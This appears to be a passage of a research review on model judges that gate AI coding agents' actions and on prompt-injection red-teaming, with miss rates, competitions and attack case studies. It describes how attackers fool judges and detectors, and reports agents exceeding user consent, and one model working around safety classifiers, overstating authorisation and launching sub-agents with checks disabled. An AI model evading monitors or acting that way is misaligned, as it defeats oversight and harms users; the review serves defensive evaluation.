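YoloFS-Ext suits Caper well, because the hidden harm always changes a file and the report always lists changed files. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew how Caper worked. Such an attacker could write a program that does nothing harmful when it detects the sandbox, or that delays its damage. Since the report includes file contents, an attacker could also plant text in a file for the judge to read.

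Caper could help with Willison's malicious package. If the package tried to read the user's access keys during installation, the report would show the attempt. The sandbox would first have to let the agent reach the package repository. Wu and colleagues consider this access safe because anything downloaded stays in the container and disappears if Caper restores the snapshot.

Actions on outside systems are harder to judge, because restoring a container can't undo them. If an agent tried to delete old branches from a shared server, Caper's network block would stop the command before it had any effect. The report would show an attempted connection to the server, so the judge would still have to decide from the command and the words "clean up old branches".

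## How often model judges are wrong

Two rates measure how often a model judge is wrong. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero but a false-block rate of 100%.

Published miss rates range from below 1% to above 80%, and the test cases vary more than the judges do. A command that sends a password file to a stranger is easy to recognise, while a deletion that goes slightly further than the user asked is hard to judge, even for people.

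### Anthropic's figures for each stage

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the two-stage judge in Claude Code's auto mode, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. It measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused at the time or someone had flagged later, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised.

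| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Exfiltration attempts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false blocks, but it also raised the share of overeager actions that got through from about one in fifteen to one in six.

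The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, 9 of which were misses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The synthetic cases give a narrower range, about 4% to 7%, although real leaks may look different from generated ones. The 52 cases also include only overeager actions that somebody noticed, and the ones people missed may be harder for a judge to recognise too.

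In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, if a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the judge might accept this as permission for a force-push. It could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewriting the judge's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

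Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had been bypassing all permission checks, but says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

### When dangerous actions are rare

How often a block is correct depends on how common dangerous actions are, as well as on the judge's error rates. Suppose that 20 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. This number is an assumption, but it shows how the rates combine:

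| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Dangerous actions let through | about 1 | about 3 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | about 19 | about 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | about 848 | about 40 |
| Correct blocks | 19 of 867 (2%) | 17 of 57 (30%) |

Most blocks are wrong even with both stages, because there are 499 harmless actions for every dangerous one. If only 2 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2 of 42 blocks would be correct. As the table shows, the fast stage alone would catch about two more dangerous actions but wrongly block about 800 more harmless ones, which is why Anthropic accepts the extra misses.

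An agent usually has to retry only once after a wrong block, so a judge can be useful even if most of its blocks are mistakes. But the number of blocks is a poor measure of how much harm the judge has prevented. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and presents this as evidence that the judge is effective. False blocks alone could produce that figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 calls has about a 10% chance of including at least one false block.

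The miss rate applies to each attempt, and a blocked agent can try again. If the judge's mistakes were independent, an agent that tried three versions of a dangerous action would get at least one past the judge 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a judge that blocks one version will often block the next.

### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

Codex's judge, Auto-review, denied 7 of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot. Trębacz and colleagues also ran it on a sample of user-approved requests from March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% aren't necessarily mistakes, since people sometimes approve requests they haven't understood.

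OpenAI's internal traffic contains few dangerous actions, so the safety tests relied on synthetic cases:

| Test | Result |
| :- | :- |
| Overeager actions that leak data, weaken security or can't be reversed | Denied 90.3% |
| Planted instructions to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data | Denied 99.3% |
| Planted instructions in all harm categories, including deletion and tampering | Denied 90.2% |
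| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a set of recorded agent runs | Denied at least one action in 96.1% of runs |

The 99.3% figure leaves out destructive deletions and data tampering, and a footnote gives the lower result with those included. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review allowed the missed cases mostly because it rated the harm as too minor to block, and they often agreed. If so, some of the drop comes from disagreement about what counts as dangerous. The MonitoringBench result is also easier to achieve than it looks, because a run counts as a success if the judge denies any one of its actions, even if it allows others that cause harm.

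OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager cases, and the judge in Anthropic's Claude Code missed 17%. This doesn't show that OpenAI's judge is better, because one company used synthetic cases and the other used real ones, and 9.7% is within the uncertainty range of Anthropic's figure. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in its tests.

### The judge compared with people

Whether an 11% or 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative, which for many users is an approval prompt. For the study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

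The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's published counts give the full overlap:

| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the judge would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to only 943. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed flat.

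The drop over a session is good evidence of approval fatigue, because the testers had the same kind of task and environment throughout. The 13.6% figure is harder to apply to ordinary users. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. They knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, and may have assumed the test environment was safe. A programmer whose own database was at risk might have read the prompts more carefully.

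The test was also fairly easy for the judge. The commands were clearly dangerous and replaced a prompt in the middle of unrelated work, so the judge was unlikely to think the user's request authorised them. The judge had more trouble with the 52 real overeager actions, which were dangerous because the agent went slightly too far with something the user wanted. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the tester experiment.

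Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference held at every level of severity.

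This comparison covers real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do different tasks. The flagged sessions are also a selected group, so the percentages don't give the rate of harm across all sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it graded. The result agrees with the tester experiment but can't show how much of the difference the judge caused.

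### Apollo Research's retest

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data exfiltration, safety-related threats and a wide range of other failures. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

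Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but let through about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The results on unseen attacks matter most here, because Anthropic couldn't have written rules for those attacks individually. The improvement makes sense, since these checks give the judge facts it can't get from a command's text. However, Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false blocks, and a judge can miss fewer attacks just by blocking more. Anthropic also warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the judge's weaknesses.

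### Requests that leave the limits unclear

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in its first weeks and got much worse results. They wrote 128 requests for server and deployment work. Each made the user's goal clear but left some limit open, such as which targets to include or how far the effects could reach. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something, and they compared auto mode's decision on each one with a reference answer.

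Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason was that the judge doesn't check edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the file that recorded the system's state. They did this most often in clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions that went too far.

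The other reason was the judge's errors. Of the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. It was slightly less likely to block a dangerous action than a harmless one, so on these requests users could infer almost nothing from a block about whether the action was dangerous.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the choice of requests, and don't see the two results as contradictory. This is reasonable, because they deliberately made every request ambiguous, and ordinary users are often more specific. Anthropic has also given the judge more information since April. But the judge still doesn't check edits inside the project, and Anthropic found that unclear consent was the weakness behind its own misses. For a user who often writes requests like "clean up old branches", the 17% figure is probably too optimistic.

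### Whether an action is within the user's limits

A judge has to work out the limits of a task from the user's request. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different models do this. The study used agents doing penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems and says which ones are off limits. The easiest way to complete each task crossed one of the client's limits. Five professional penetration testers labelled all 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs and, by majority vote, classed 7.7% as violations.

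Caldwell and colleagues tested eight models as judges and varied how much of the session each could read. With only a general policy and the proposed call, seven of the eight caught almost no violations. When they could also read the user's request, the eight models caught between 60% and 94%. This supports judging each action against the request, because the general policy could not specify which of a particular client's servers were off limits.

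The table shows some of the results. The last column is calculated from the published figures for the share of calls blocked and the share of blocks that were correct.

| Judge and what it read | Violations caught | Blocks that were correct | Harmless calls blocked |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GLM-5.2, request and earlier tool calls | 87% | 50% | 7% |
| GLM-5.2, full session | 86% | 53% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, request only | 94% | 39% | 13% |
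| Claude Sonnet 4.6, request only | 81% | 42% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, request and earlier tool calls | 43% | 58% | 3% |

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did best overall, with an F1 score of 0.66 out of 1. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of blocks that were correct. Caldwell and colleagues also scored each human expert against the majority of the others, and the experts averaged 0.78. All five experts agreed on 88.1% of the calls, so a judge can't be expected to match the labels perfectly.

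The Sonnet 4.6 results are relevant to Claude Code because Anthropic's March judge used the same model and also read the user's messages and tool calls. With this input, Sonnet 4.6 caught 43% of the violations, compared with 81% when it read only the request. GLM-5.2 improved when it could read the earlier calls. These results suggest that developers need to choose the judge's input separately for each model. The 43% isn't a measurement of Claude Code, because Anthropic's judge has a different policy and a second stage, and most of its users don't do penetration testing.

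Violations were also far more common in this test than they probably are in ordinary coding. If GLM-5.2 kept these error rates across 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, it would block about 17 of the dangerous actions and about 700 harmless ones. Ordinary coding should be easier to judge, because fewer harmless actions come close to a forbidden one.

Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination only once and didn't include anyone trying to deceive the judge. Leaving out attackers favours the versions that read the full session, since an attacker could plant text in the tool results they read.

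### Refunds, payments and other costly actions

*WebGuard* (2025) described an early judge for web agents. The judge examined the current page, predicted what a click or other action would do, and rated the risk as safe, low or high. Such a rating can distinguish a search from a purchase, but it doesn't show whether the agent may make the purchase, which depends on the owner's permission.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how often model judges are wrong, using 50 scenarios involving actions such as refunds, transfers, code deployment and document signing. Each scenario has four versions with the same action and policy, two with valid permission and two without. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager withdraws it. A judge that always blocks refunds, or always allows them, gets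 half of the versions wrong.

The main test had 80 permitted and 80 forbidden cases. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS Safeguard and Qwen3.5-27B with step-by-step reasoning got all 160 right. The other six setups made mistakes. Nemotron, a safety model from NVIDIA, allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed 72. That isn't surprising, since a request to transfer money contains nothing offensive whether or not the sender has permission.

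The perfect scores didn't hold up on a harder set of 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems. Here the systems' own software supplied the right answers. Jing and colleagues also calculated what would happen if several judges had to agree before an action could run:

| Judge | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests approved (of 767) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
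| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| All three | 0 | 502 |

Adding the larger Qwen model to the smaller one removed 260 wrong approvals and only 8 correct ones. Adding GPT-OSS Safeguard to the larger Qwen model removed one wrong approval but blocked 171 more permitted requests. A second judge is therefore worth adding only if it catches enough of the first judge's mistakes to justify the additional false blocks.

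Jing and colleagues also found that many apparent denials were software failures. In one setup, Qwen3.5-9B had to explain its decision in a fixed format, and it often produced an answer that the software couldn't read, so the software blocked the action. None of the 80 forbidden actions ran, but the judge had correctly denied only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 because it couldn't read the judge's answers. Only 10 of the 80 permitted actions ran.

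When the software forced the model to use the right format, the judge still let no forbidden actions through, and 71 permitted ones ran. Compared with a simpler setup that asked only for a decision, the forced format allowed 13 more permitted actions but wrongly blocked two that had worked before, including a refund that the employee had authority to issue. A company that changes its judge therefore has to check important actions individually as well as the totals.

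These tests gave the judge a complete description of the action and the relevant permissions. On a shopping site, a judge may first have to work out what a click would do. Jing and colleagues used simulated accounts and single decisions, so their results don't measure how often a judge gets that wrong.

### Adding a judge to fixed rules

Two 2026 systems first check each action against fixed rules, then send only some actions to a model judge. Comparing each full system with its rules alone shows what the model adds.

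*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses a shell command's structure, the files it would affect and its resemblance to known attacks. Its rules allow commands that look safe and block those that look dangerous. A model judge decides only some of the unclear ones, 23 of 549 in the main test. In *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a model instead reviews everything the rules don't block, and the stricter of the two decisions applies.

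| Test set and system | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 549 commands from Liu and colleagues, model judge alone | 32.7% | 11.3% |
| The same commands, rules alone | 24.1% | 1.8% |
| The same commands, rules and judge | 24.1% | 0.9% |
| 300 actions from Yang, model judge alone | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| The same actions, rules alone | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| The same actions, rules and judge | 0.8% | 9.0% |
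| 630 further actions from Yang, model judge alone | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| The same actions, rules alone | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| The same actions, rules and judge | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The judge had opposite effects in CARE and AgentTrust because of its position in each system. In CARE, it could release commands that the rules would otherwise have blocked, so it reduced false blocks but caught no additional dangerous actions. Its only effect was to release three harmless commands that copied files between computers. In AgentTrust, the judge could only add restrictions, so it caught more dangerous actions but also blocked more harmless ones. The reasoning stage in Claude Code has the same role as the judge in CARE.

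Yang recommends the combined system where an undetected dangerous action would be very damaging, and the rules alone for everyday coding. That choice also depends on speed. The rules in AgentTrust took about 2 milliseconds, while a decision that involved the model usually took more than a second.

False blocks can noticeably lower the share of multi-step tasks an agent completes. Liu and colleagues gave an agent 300 harmless tasks, with up to five turns for each. It completed 65.3% of them without any checks and the same share with CARE, which blocked 4 commands. With the model judge alone, which blocked 176 commands, it completed 57.7%.

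Both sets of results probably overstate how well the rules work. Liu and colleagues tuned CARE on other commands from the same collections as the main test. On two of three collections that CARE had not been tuned on, the model judge alone had a higher F1 score. Yang wrote both the rules and the correct answers for AgentTrust, and added rules after seeing which of the 630 further actions the system got wrong. Yang also counts a warning on a harmless action as a false block, even if the action could still run.

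The miss rates for the judges working alone, 32.7% and 2.3%, differ partly because the two studies used different models and test cases. Even the same judging software can err in opposite directions. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, blocked 96.2% of harmless actions when it ran on DeepSeek-V3 in Yang's 300-action test. Jing and colleagues ran it three times on Qwen3.5-9B, and each time it allowed between 60 and 80 of the 80 forbidden actions. A published error rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and software, and a developer who changes any of these has to measure the rate again.

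A combined system also can't catch harm that neither its rules nor its model can detect from the command. When Wu and colleagues tested CARE on ordinary-looking commands that ran a harmful tool, 69.6% of the tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval system.

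## What red-teaming with planted instructions has found

Most published error rates for model judges come from tests in which nobody revised an attack after it failed. A real attacker can read the developer's description of the defence first, then revise an attack many times. In red-teaming for prompt injection, people or software plant instructions in content that an agent will read, then record how often the agent carries them out.

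In 2025 researchers broke 12 published defences, most of them in more than 90% of cases. In July 2026 a testing company ran 720 attacks against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Models improved between the two tests, which also measured different things.

### What an attack success rate measures

The simplest test uses a fixed set of attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* gives a coding agent 45 tasks, of which 35 contain a planted instruction and 10 are harmless. The agent works in a container with no network connection and some fake secrets as bait. In this kind of test, the attack success rate is the share of the prepared attacks that work. The test is easy to repeat, so it is good for comparing two versions of an agent. But a developer can train a model to resist those attacks without making it resist new ones.

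An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop in which the attacker tries some attacks, scores them and uses the best to write the next batch. The success rate is then closer to the share of scenarios in which a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, however many attempts fail first.

In a public competition, many people try to break the same agents for prize money. The success rate can look reassuringly low if the organisers divide successes by all attempts, including beginners' first tries. An attacker who succeeds once in 200 attempts has a success rate of 0.5%, but can then use the working attack on real users.

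Some developers instead report how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. VentureBeat gives such figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. If each attempt on the graphical interface without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% by the 25th attempt. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to break than others.

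Google generates attacks automatically to test Chrome's agent. According to Parker, security researchers write a varied set of attacks and language models expand it. The system builds isolated test sites designed to derail the agent. It prioritizes content that lets one attacker reach many users, such as social media posts and ads, and attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as payments or leaked passwords.

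Chrome's engineers use the success rate to see whether a change has made the agent easier or harder to attack. Parker gives no figures, and any figures would be hard to compare with other tests because they would depend on the attacks the researchers started with. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries, which may bring in attacks that Google's own system wouldn't generate.

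### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. Some were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model, and the rest to stop prompt injection. The table shows results for seven of the second kind:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
| :- | :- | :- |
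| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to follow it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model scans for attacks | Above 90% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

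With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the attack success rates for the first three defences had been as low as 1% or 2%. On those results alone, the defences seemed to have nearly solved the problem.

The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario. On a selected subset of those scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%. The participants' success matters because they had limited information, while the automated attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score, which an outsider usually wouldn't have.

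These results should make developers cautious about relying on spotlighting, which Chrome uses, and on models that scan what the agent reads, which both Chrome and Claude Code use. Those models are similar in purpose to the detectors in the study. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks looked like ordinary text, so a detector couldn't flag them without also flagging a lot of harmless content. Combining several detectors didn't solve this, though the researchers still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

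The study didn't test the full set of protections in Chrome or Claude Code. It also ignored the resources an attack required, because the aim was to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. None of the 12 defences confined the agent as a sandbox does.

### Hundreds of people against thirteen models

AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored a larger competition in late 2025, on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

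Each participant controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a comment in a code file. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, finish with a message that gave the user no sign of the attack. For example, an agent might mark an important email as read and then leave it out of an otherwise normal summary.

Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one participant succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (35%). For somebody worried about a determined attacker, this figure is more relevant than the rate per attempt, which describes a typical attempt by a mixed group of people.

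Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the models were still failing at about the same rate when the competition ended. No single method explains the results. The organisers sorted the attacks into 27 strategies, and the most successful worked in only 4.3% of the attempts that used it. However, one template worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker who can break the most resistant model therefore has a good chance of breaking the others with the same attack. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

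More capable models weren't reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to planted instructions, and that link could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the test, but 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than the model's general ability.

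Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates are averages over hundreds of people, so the best participants can succeed more often, and an attacker with more time or money might do better than any of them. The competition also tested models in simulated tasks, without the judges and sandboxes that a finished product may have.

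Gray Swan held further rounds in 2026, the latest in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection. The report also describes a three-week public bounty, sponsored by Reflection and other AI companies, for attacks on production agent harnesses. A production harness is closer than the bare model to what users run, since it can include safeguards that the model lacks.

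### Newer models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's models have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark that gave the attacker 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The rate was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, and no attack worked.

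Later models seem to have kept these gains. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of those models' system card, notes better resistance to indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested.

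TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's August results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. The average failure rate for indirect attacks was much higher, at 3.77%, and is the better guide for someone whose agent reads strangers' web pages.

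### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Most of these tests examine models without the judge that a product adds. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare complete agents, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026.

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data. The table shows Anthropic's published results:

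| Agent | Protection | Successful attacks |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The results are better evidence about Anthropic's models than about its judge. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successful attacks in 2,160 runs. Auto mode would then have had only two attacks to prevent, and a difference that small could be chance.

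For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks with full access and 42 with Auto-review. The protections clearly helped, but full access also turns off Codex's sandbox, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reviewer.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. None of the models in the results was the target, which makes the comparison between the companies fairer, though attacks developed on one Claude model might work better on other Claude models. They might also work on other companies' models, since attacks that broke the most resistant model in the Gray Swan results often worked on its competitors. Adapted attacks defeated the 12 defences in 2025, but nobody adapted these attacks to Opus 5 or the other models in the table.

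Both agents also used the same browser tools, built by Trajectory Labs. This kept the comparison simple but left out the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, so either product might do better in normal use. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change them.

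### What zero successes can show

An attack's true success rate can be above zero even if it never succeeds in testing. Suppose each run has the same chance *p* of a successful attack, and the runs are independent. The chance of no successes in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for *p* at the value that makes this chance 5%, because a result of zero would be surprising if *p* were any higher. For a large *n*, this limit is about 3 divided by *n*.

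If the 720 runs were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.4%. They probably weren't, because each scenario repeated the same attack ten times, and an attack that has failed once against a model is more likely than an unrelated attack to fail again. Dziemian and colleagues saw the same kind of dependence in successes. When they repeated attacks that had broken a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on that model, compared with 0.5% to a few percent of first attempts.

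Counting only the 72 scenarios is more cautious and gives a limit of about 4%, so up to one in 25 similar scenarios could contain an attack that works. The ten repetitions still help, because they would almost certainly have exposed an attack that works half the time. Testing three models doesn't lower this limit much for any one of them, since all three faced the same scenarios.

The difference matters when agents read a lot of hostile content. If a company's agents encountered 1,000 planted instructions, a 0.4% success rate would mean four successful attacks and a 4% rate would mean 40, though the actual number could be zero. Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested, and attackers can use other kinds.

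### Harmless-looking steps that do harm together

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated in August 2026. The attack led Claude Code to run malicious code while using Opus 5 in auto mode, and Rehberger reported that it worked about 80% of the time. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported no successful attacks against the same model in the same mode.

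The two results are compatible, because Rehberger used a type of attack that the 72 scenarios may not have included. In this type of attack, each step can look like a normal part of the agent's work, while the steps together cause harm. A judge that reviews the steps separately may have no reason to block any of them. Showing it the earlier tool calls helps only if it works out what the whole sequence will do, and that may depend on a file the judge hasn't read.

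In a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode's judge, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command. Developers can reduce this risk by making it easy for an agent to undo its own recent actions, although an attacker might then try to disguise a destructive command as a clean-up.

Some programmers questioned whether this was prompt injection. A commenter on the discussion site Lobsters pointed out that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and described it as an attack in which the agent misunderstands its environment. The distinction matters because Claude Code's probe looks for text that tries to redirect the agent, and this attack may contain none. Success rates for planted instructions don't cover this kind of attack either.

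In July, researchers showed that instructions planted as hidden text in an open-source project could lead both Claude Code and Codex to run malicious code while reviewing the project, even with a model judge on, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. One of the affected models was Claude Sonnet 5, which had no failures in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. A demonstration needs only one working attack, so it can't show how common such attacks are, but this one shows that a model with no failures in one test can still be vulnerable.

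Results can also be much worse when the malicious text is the task itself. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, describes a July benchmark by Singh, Yang and Chen that gave coding agents malicious issues (requests to fix a bug or add a feature). Across Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, 66.5% of the issues got past every safeguard. All the refusals came from the models rather than the agents' other defences.

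Issues written by strangers are difficult for any judge that compares an agent's action with the user's request. If a programmer tells the agent to carry out such an issue, the stranger's text becomes part of the request, and a harmful change can look authorised. A team that sends issues to an agent automatically needs to decide who may write them, or have somebody read them first.

Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode removes the risk, and its August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Like Willison, Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox without access keys. This would limit the damage from all the attacks in this group, whether or not they count as prompt injection.

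### Attacks on the judge

An attacker can also try to mislead the judge directly. Trębacz and colleagues report that both automated and human red-teaming found cases where Auto-review "could be misled into approving commands". They were still working on fixes when they published the 99.3% denial rate for synthetic injections.

The easiest way to mislead a judge is through text it reads. An instruction planted in a web page could reach Codex's reviewer as well as the agent, but not Claude Code's judge or Chrome's critic. To mislead those two, an attacker has to get the agent to propose an action that looks acceptable, and Rehberger's result shows that this can work.

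*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 studies and found significant vulnerabilities in model judges, including injection attacks that made a judge choose the answer an attacker wanted. Many of these judges compare or grade text. A judge for agent actions has a narrower job, so the attacks' success rates may not carry over, but it is still a language model interpreting text that someone else may have influenced.

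The agent can mislead its judge without an outside attacker. The review of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card says that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task, including by overstating what the user had authorised. In fewer than one in 10,000 cases, it started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. This supports Anthropic's decision to keep the agent's own explanations out of the judge's input. OpenAI, whose reviewer does read the agent's visible updates, monitors Codex for attempts to game the reviewer.

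Attacks that fool a model judge can also distort test results, because researchers often use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. Nasr and colleagues found that these graders can be fooled in the same ways as other models, so they checked every successful attack by hand. In the Gray Swan competition, code checked in most scenarios whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model graded whether the agent's final message hid it. The code checks are more reliable, because an attacker can't persuade code that a tool call did or didn't happen.
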